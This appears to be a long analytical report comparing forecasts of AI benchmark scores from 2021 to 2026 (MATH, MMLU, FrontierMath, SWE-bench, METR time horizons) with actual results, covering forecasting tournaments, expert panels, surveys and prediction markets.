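In 2021, forecasters had little reason to expect the 50% result from larger versions of existing models alone. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need new algorithms if that continued. To predict the result, forecasters would have had to anticipate better methods as well, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which only took off in 2022.

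### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 in a one-hour session with his research group, and published them with his reasoning in July 2022. Hypermind and Metaculus also collected forecasts of the same scores.

| Forecasters | Median for MATH | Median for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to 82% |
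| **Result, June 2023** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Steinhardt estimated how much the MATH score might rise from each likely improvement, such as more training data or a better way to choose among Minerva's answers. He expected a large lab that tried to improve on Minerva to gain about 21 points, which would take the score to 71%.

Steinhardt also looked at the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since MATH came out, and at that rate it would reach 85% in June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks, including those in the Dynabench chart, had often risen more slowly after a large early jump. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its previous pace, which again gave 71%.

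He then allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, partly because labs seldom published leading language models. He finally raised his median to 73%, closer to the Metaculus forecast. The distribution was wide, from 55% at the 10th percentile to 90% at the 90th.

The actual score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 further training on mathematics. Steinhardt had listed most of the reasons for the improvement in advance, but forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

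The contest's rules also affected this result. The OpenAI paper included a better method of choosing among answers, which raised the score by about another 10 points, but the higher score didn't count because the method was trained on data that the rules didn't allow. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's median would have been several points too low instead of slightly too high.

For MMLU, Steinhardt started from the results of two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better in science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that matched the better of the two in every subject would score about 74.2%. Steinhardt then allowed for another year of progress and set his median forecast at 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

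The median forecast on Hypermind in July was 72.5%, lower than this combination of existing models would have scored. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly at the time. The forecasters had until 14 August to revise their forecasts, but GPT-4's score was still far outside their final distribution. Some of them may never have updated their 2021 forecasts, as one commenter on Steinhardt's 2023 post suggested. They did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still included the result.

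A few people already knew part of the MMLU result that surprised forecasters. Another commenter, who took part in the Hypermind contest, learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did and then declined to answer the MMLU question.

Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters were both well calibrated on these two questions, but that is a small sample. A forecaster with accurate distributions would see both results fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles only a quarter of the time, and one whose distributions were too wide would see this more often.

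### The last two rounds

Official results for Hypermind's 2024 and 2025 rounds do not seem to be public. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which used the same rules and dates, was still awaiting resolution in October 2025. But the best score on a benchmark never falls, so earlier results are enough to judge most of the MATH forecasts.

| Deadline | Hypermind median, 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best MATH score |
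|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

The lower limit for 2025 comes from Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate Metaculus question that resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Its forecasters' final prediction was 95%, but this is weak evidence of foresight because they could revise it until the closing day, and OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% more than three months earlier.

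The 2021 forecasts for MATH were too low in all four years, by more than 37 points each time. The Metaculus forecast for June 2025 was much closer, at most 12 points too low. Its median implied that the best system would get 12% of the problems wrong, but the true figure was 5.2% or less.

The Metaculus forecast for June 2024 is harder to judge. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code had scored 84.3% by August 2023, slightly above the forecast's median of 83%. Commenters on Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such results should count, because people usually enter these contests without calculators.

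On MMLU, the Metaculus median for June 2024 was 88%. Gemini Ultra had passed that with 90.0% in December 2023.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant subject or superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four stages, they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the institute.

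Participants in the tournament predicted the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. They also predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

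| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are best understood as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, or of a gold medal at least as early. They can't be the probabilities of the exact scores, because when a score can take hundreds of values, even an excellent forecaster gives each one a very small chance. On this reading, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the real one, so the result was at about their 91st percentile and about the experts' 79th.

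None of the three benchmark results was a great shock, since all fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of both groups' forecasts. The olympiad result fell outside that range for superforecasters. But all eight probabilities in the table are below 50%, whereas such probabilities would average 50% over many questions if the forecasts were accurate, because results would fall above and below the median equally often.

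If the four questions had been unrelated, accurate forecasts would produce an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the experts' about once in 25. But all four depended on progress in language models, and two were about mathematics, so the evidence is weaker than these odds imply. Telling whether such misses show a lasting bias would require a larger set of forecasts.

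Superforecasters' first forecasts for the MATH benchmark were much worse than their final ones. Their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva paper, which came out close to the deadline for initial forecasts. Experts, who were more likely to have seen it, did not make the same mistake.

### Did experts do better than superforecasters?

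In 2023 Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind's forecasters. The XPT's questions were about 2024, so he didn't have the results yet and compared its forecasts with Metaculus' latest ones instead. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score in 2024 would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'.

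The results made both groups look slightly more accurate, but confirmed that experts had done better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute put the actual MMLU score at about the superforecasters' 93rd percentile and the experts' 75th.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's work that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence makes the same claim about researchers. The evidence that they improved is thin, because researchers made no formal forecasts in the first year and Steinhardt's low opinion of his colleagues' foresight came from casual conversations. He suggests that the researchers who register forecasts may be better forecasters than average, and that people think harder when they have to give numbers.

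Experts also underestimated progress that benchmarks don't measure. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning experts in mid-2022 about when AI would reach practical milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that they thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this within months.

The experts' advantage on AI may also partly reflect optimism about technology in general. On the XPT's climate questions, experts were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected too much. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

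Across all 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Most of these questions were about subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly.

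Benchmark scores were changing quickly in 2022. A forecast of no change would have put MATH at 50.3% in 2024, well below the score it had reached by June 2023. Extending its early rise of 2.9 points a month would have given an impossible score of 120% by June 2024.

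## How did the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

People who followed AI closely predicted benchmark scores at the end of 2025 fairly accurately. Forecasts for 2026 and later were mostly too low, and AI systems passed some of them within weeks. The main evidence comes from an online survey, a monthly panel of experts, and two writers who published forecasts and later reviewed them.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

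AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

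| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |

On every benchmark, the median forecaster predicted more than half of the rise that followed. In 2021, by contrast, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise by about six points in a year, but it rose by 43.

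The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after.

#### Why were the forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench wrong?

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI read the explanations to find out what went wrong. On Cybench, some people argued that the hacking tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic published the winning score, from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was scored on, out of 40 in the benchmark.

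The forecasters also had an outdated starting score. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, but later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated starting score could explain almost half of the 20-point miss.

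Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that programming suits reasoning models, or that companies were putting special effort into this benchmark. Others noted that the best score was already 72% and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and thinks the forecasts may have missed by chance.

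The starting score probably contributed to the error here too. The 72% was o3's announced score, which AI Digest later excluded because it allowed five attempts at each task. The best score that did count in December 2024 was 62%. The median forecast of 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds over 71.7%. The same gain from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. This can't be the whole explanation, because some respondents started from the older figure of 55%.

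#### How firm are the other results?

The RE-Bench result is uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better. Some respondents had predicted scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible average.

OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change. The forecasters were therefore predicting scores on a somewhat different test from the one models took in December.

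#### Did forecasters know how uncertain they were?

Fewer than half of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained the result. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. This is good calibration overall, but all the ranges concern the same five results, so it is much weaker evidence than 684 forecasts of different results would be.

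The respondents did worse at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges included the actual figure.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Lifland explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI boosts people's work. Forecasters had until 25 January 2026 to answer. The questions are about all of 2026, so the organisers can't score the forecasts until the year ends.

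In mid-2026, traders already considered some similar outcomes almost certain. In Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, they gave a 99% chance that the best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 would reach 80% by the end of the year. They gave the same chance for Tier 4, where the best score had been 31.3% at the end of 2025.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

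The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people about AI every month and plans to continue for three years. The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

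In the first survey, in mid-2025, the panel predicted the best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Participants knew that the best score in Epoch AI's tests was 19%. Each expert gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The table below shows the middle answer for each, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

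| End of | Experts' 25th percentile | Experts' median | Experts' 75th percentile | Public's median | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 38% | 94% (September 2026) |
| 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% | 50% | 94% (September 2026) |

The 2025 result was high, but just inside the typical expert's middle range. The longer forecasts were much worse. The typical expert saw only a one in four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and a model reached 94% with more than four years left. The panel didn't ask about the end of 2026, but the midpoint between the experts' medians for 2025 and 2027 is 43%.

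Part of the rise to 94% may come from changes to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, no model could have properly earned more than about 58% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, since a problem can contain an error and still have the right official answer. Even before the update, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% by March 2026, close to the 55% that experts had forecast for 21 months later.

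#### What did the experts expect to happen?

The experts' medians imply that progress would slow sharply. Going from 19% in April 2025 to 31% in December is a rise of 0.9 a year in log-odds. The experts expected a rise of 0.5 a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, and 0.3 a year after that. Scores on the recent benchmarks compared earlier in this report typically rose by 1.7 a year.

Murphy and colleagues also collected the participants' reasons. People with high forecasts pointed to MATH and GPQA, where scores had gone from low to high in about three years. They also noted that computers can check mathematical answers, which makes them useful for training. People with low forecasts doubted that language models could do creative mathematics, or that companies would keep trying to improve at it. Some thought there was too little good mathematical text to train on.

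Participants with high forecasts and those with low forecasts both reasoned from an S-shaped curve. One participant with a high forecast expected faster gains as scores approached 50%. Those with low forecasts commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and the flat part of the curve was near. That view was hard to justify with the score at 19%. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so the fastest progress would have been over only if the benchmark's ceiling was below about 40%.

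#### LiveCodeBench Pro

In its fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. The benchmark takes its problems from programming contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics, and its creators keep adding new ones so that models can't have memorised them.

The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The best score can't fall, so the 2030 forecast came true about five years early.

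A reader of the institute's post objected that this set contained only 15 hard problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved five, only two of which had not been solved before. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the best score suggested.

The objection is partly valid. With 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 33% runs from about 12% to 62%. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck grows as more models try. But a single model that solves five problems is more useful than several that can solve one each, and the question was about the best single model. The experts' forecast for 2026 equated to about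 two of the 15 problems.

#### Was the score 33% or 53%?

Todd gives a much higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%. The LiveCodeBench Pro paper reports that the best model at the time solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, so Todd's figure may refer to the medium problems. It could also be a later result on the hard problems, since eight out of 15 is 53.3%. Todd compares the figure with the panel's forecasts, which would make sense only if it refers to the hard problems.

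It is unclear from the sources which explanation is right. The 33% figure is safer to use because the Forecasting Research Institute specifies the model, the difficulty and the set of problems. Both figures are at least as high as the experts' median forecast for 2030, so the choice between them affects only how far off the forecast was.

#### An eight-month forecast that lasted three weeks

In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a task AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. This measure is a stricter version of METR's usual time horizon, which requires only 50%. The best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

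On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

The forecasts were close to what the long-run trend implied. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, as they had on average since 2019, the 1.5-hour horizon in April would have grown to 3.4 hours by the end of December. If they had doubled every four months, it would have grown to 6.4 hours. Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted six hours.

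Experts expected a much slower pace after 2026. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so under the experts' forecast each doubling would take around two and a half years or more.

### Cotra's forecast and its retraction

Ajeya Cotra of METR came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but in a review in Planned Obsolescence she found that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before the o3 announcement.

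On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026. The longest 50%-reliability time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run pace, it would grow to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that pace. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

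In early March, seven weeks after the forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the result for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is far above Cotra's original forecast for December. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and for many of the long ones it had estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even a recently expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

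Cotra therefore relied more on results from individual tasks than on the estimate. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

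#### How did the year end?

METR did have to build new tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a result of 27 hours on those tasks, which is close to Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours and far below the March guess of over 100.

The January forecast may still have been too low for the tasks it was about. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to about 70 hours by November. The gap between 70 and 27 hours suggests that the February estimate was too high, or that the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length. The March guess can't be scored well because it was for tasks like the old ones, which could no longer measure the best models.

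The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. The new set includes some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

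Cotra's other benchmark forecasts for 2026 were also too low, but by less than most people's. Cotra expected 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and about 80% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of the year. The index had reached roughly 174 by November, and the FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September.

### Todd's review

In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd published a review of 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anything the leaders expected in six months should have been expected in six to 18 months.

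Three results fell within the ranges Todd had formally forecast, and two were far above them. One of those two was on LiveCodeBench Pro, where Todd had predicted a score of 23% for the end of 2026 and the experts had predicted 14%. GPT-5.2 had already scored higher than both forecasts by the start of that year.

The other miss, on FrontierMath, may be smaller than Todd thinks. The review compares a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 with September's score of 94%, but the panel asked about 2025 and 2027, not 2026. Todd also calls this forecast more optimistic than most, which fits 2025, for which the experts' median forecast was 31%, but not 2027, for which it was 55%. If the 32% was for the end of 2025, Todd was nine points too low, since the actual score was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for 2030 was 97%, which is much closer than the experts' 75% to the score models have already reached.

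One mistake Todd identifies behind the low forecasts was often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, but it did. The panel's experts were even more cautious about time horizons in spring 2026, when their median forecast matched the old trend.

The second mistake was to judge progress in percentage points instead of log-odds, which led Todd to expect too little progress on benchmarks with low scores. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts after that.

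Predicting AI's progress in mathematical research would have required more than better benchmark forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. Six of the seven problems were still unsolved. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

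### Which groups did better, and why?

Forecasts differed most clearly between people who follow AI closely and the general public. AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, while the panel's experts forecast 31% and the public 27%. The AI Digest respondents were the most accurate even though they answered about half a year before the panel. But many of them had seen a more optimistic score for o3, OpenAI's own 24%, while the panel saw 19%.

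Enthusiasm for AI doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The early Metaculus median of 65.7% for the same score was much too high. It had fallen to 42.4% by the time 22 people had answered, but the later answers may reflect scores published during the year. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a similar record. Three of its staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They did well on Cybench, where most people underestimated progress, but expected too much on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in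 July, which means that a year of progress in the scenario was taking about 16 months.

The panel's benchmark questions give little support to Todd's low ranking of superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and superforecasters were slightly more accurate on time horizons. Across all the panel's early questions about AI progress, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. Company leaders are hard to rank because they mostly predicted broad milestones, such as human-level AI, and rarely gave benchmark scores.

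An expert's field made little difference to their forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

The length of the forecast mattered more. The AI Digest respondents forecast only a year ahead, and the panel's experts were also reasonably close over a few months. The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 went wrong because they expected progress to slow down, and the error from a wrong assumption about pace grows with the length of the forecast.

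Cotra was too optimistic about 2025 benchmarks and too pessimistic about 2026 ones, even though she used similar methods and had more data the second time. Some of the apparent skill in the 2025 survey may therefore have come from optimistic forecasters happening to suit that year. The same people's forecasts for 2026 will be a better test of their skill.

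## Why are thresholds and deadlines passed so soon?

Question writers choose the thresholds and deadlines that forecasters then assign probabilities to. AI systems have passed some thresholds within weeks, mostly those set only slightly above the best score at the time. Higher thresholds usually took much longer to pass, and AI systems did not reach some of them by the deadline.

Manifold's play-money markets include many examples. Two of them are ladders, with several thresholds and one deadline. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* included 4% and 8% when the best score was 1.96%. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* started at 10% when OpenAI's o1 had scored 8.8%. Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* put expert level at 74%. Three more questions concern FrontierMath: Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30%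 performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*

The opening dates in the table are approximate. Each question includes the best score at the time, so it must have opened after the benchmark came out and before a system beat that score. The last column is the rise in log-odds from the opening score to the threshold, divided by the question's length in years. The GPQA scores are first adjusted for guessing, which turns 39% into about 19% and 74% into about 65%. Best scores on recent benchmarks typically rose by 1.7 a year in log-odds.

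| Threshold | Opened | Best score then | Deadline | Reached | Share of time used | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 8% | Oct 2023–Mar 2024 | 1.96% | End of 2027 | Mar 2024 | At most 11% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 10% | Early 2025 | 8.8% | End of 2025 | Feb 2025 | Under 10% | About 0.15 |
| FrontierMath, 30% | Nov–Dec 2024 | Under 2% | End of 2025 | Jan 2025 | 11–20% | 2.7–3.0 |
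| GPQA, 74% | Nov 2023 or later | 39% | 1 Jan 2025 | Sep 2024 | At most 73% | 1.9 or more |
| FrontierMath, 80% | Nov–Dec 2024 | Under 2% | End of 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 | 73–88% | 2.5–2.6 |
| FrontierMath, 85% | Nov–Dec 2024 | Under 2% | End of 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 | 73–88% | 2.6–2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 50% | Early 2025 | 8.8% | End of 2025 | Not in time (38%) | – | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 75% | Early 2025 | 8.8% | End of 2025 | Not in time (38%) | – | 3.7 |

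Even progress much slower than usual would have been enough to reach the first two thresholds, so it is unsurprising that they were passed early. Devin, a coding agent, scored 13.86% on SWE-bench in March 2024, passing the 4% and 8% thresholds at once, although one trader objected that its developer had used only part of the benchmark. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*. These early passes show that the question writers set the thresholds low, but not that forecasters were surprised. Traders gave the 10% threshold a 98.9% chance of being passed.

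They were more surprised by when AI reached 80% on FrontierMath. In late 2024, the median answer on Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* was 2028, and traders saw only a 20% chance of AI reaching that score by the end of 2026. Such prices are only rough estimates of probability, though. In spring 2026, traders on one Manifold market put the chance of a score above 85% before 2027 at 35%, while the 11 traders on Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* put the chance of almost the same outcome at 17%.

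Some forecasts of scores were too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) had a median forecast of 94.2% and a 25th percentile of 90.5%, but the result was 80.9%. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), about the reading test QuALITY, had a median of 80.6 and a 25th percentile of 71.4, but the result was 69.7. The early Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 also had a 25th percentile above the result. These three questions had only 10 to 36 forecasters each, but they show that a threshold set at the median forecast can easily go unreached.

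### Out-of-date starting scores

Many forecasters start from the current best score and add the improvement they expect before the deadline. If a much better model appears while a question is open, forecasts already made this way will have started from a score that was too low.

OpenAI announced o3 on about 20 December 2024, three weeks after AI Digest opened its survey for 2025. The best reported score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest notes that o3 had already exceeded the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement, even though that forecast was for the end of 2025 and only about 5% of the forecast period had passed.

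The timing also affected the survey's rankings. According to Lifland, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth in the earlier group, so the top 41 included eight forecasters from the earlier group (6%) and 33 from the later one (12%). The two groups may have differed in other ways, and Cotra came third despite answering before the announcement, on 13 December according to Planned Obsolescence.

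The new starting scores had problems too. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest updated the figures in its survey several weeks after launch, so some people based their forecasts on the old figure of 55%. AI Digest later excluded the 71.7% score, and the public version of o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath than OpenAI had announced.

A forecaster can also use an old score when a newer one is available. In spring 2026, an automated trader in Manifold's market on whether AI would reach 85% on FrontierMath argued for No because the best score was about 29%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50%. With nine months left, reaching 85% would require the score's log-odds to rise by 3.5 a year from 29%, but by only 2.3 a year from 50%.

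### Which score counts?

When a system passes a threshold can depend on whose score the question accepts. The 30% question on FrontierMath resolved Yes on 31 January 2025 because OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini. Traders in a Manifold market on the same benchmark disagreed about that figure, which came from OpenAI's own setup and was more than double Epoch AI's result. In Epoch AI's tests, the best model was still at 29% in the autumn. By those scores, models passed 30% late in the year rather than in January, which explains why this threshold looks like an exception in the table.

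AI Digest's rules excluded systems that cost more to run than people would cost to hire. In the comments on Manifold's version of the question, the survey's organisers tried to work out how much of o3's announced 25% would count. They guessed what o3 and human mathematicians would each cost per problem at scores of 8% and 25%, then looked for the score at which the costs matched. They first assumed that o3 cost $10,000 a problem at 25%, which gave a score of 16%. They then lowered that cost to $1,200, along with the cost at 8%, and got 24%.

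The GPQA question was also ambiguous, because it was unclear which expert score a model had to beat. Its 74% threshold was the experts' score on an extended set of 546 questions, after discounting mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Developers usually report only GPQA Diamond, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 78.3% in September 2024. That was above the 69.7% scored by the experts OpenAI hired but below the 81.3% reported in the GPQA paper. Traders argued about whether o1's score was enough, and the question's creator eventually favoured using Diamond. The strictest of these baselines was passed in December, when OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3. The answer was Yes either way, but up to 73% of the question's time had been used by the September result and up to 97% by the December one.

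Some questions replace the deadline with an event. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* resolved Yes on 28 August. This must have been in 2025 or later, because no OpenAI model had scored 74% by August 2024. The question therefore stayed open for at least 11 months after o1 passed the threshold, presumably because o1 did not count as the next major model.

### Answer ranges that are too narrow

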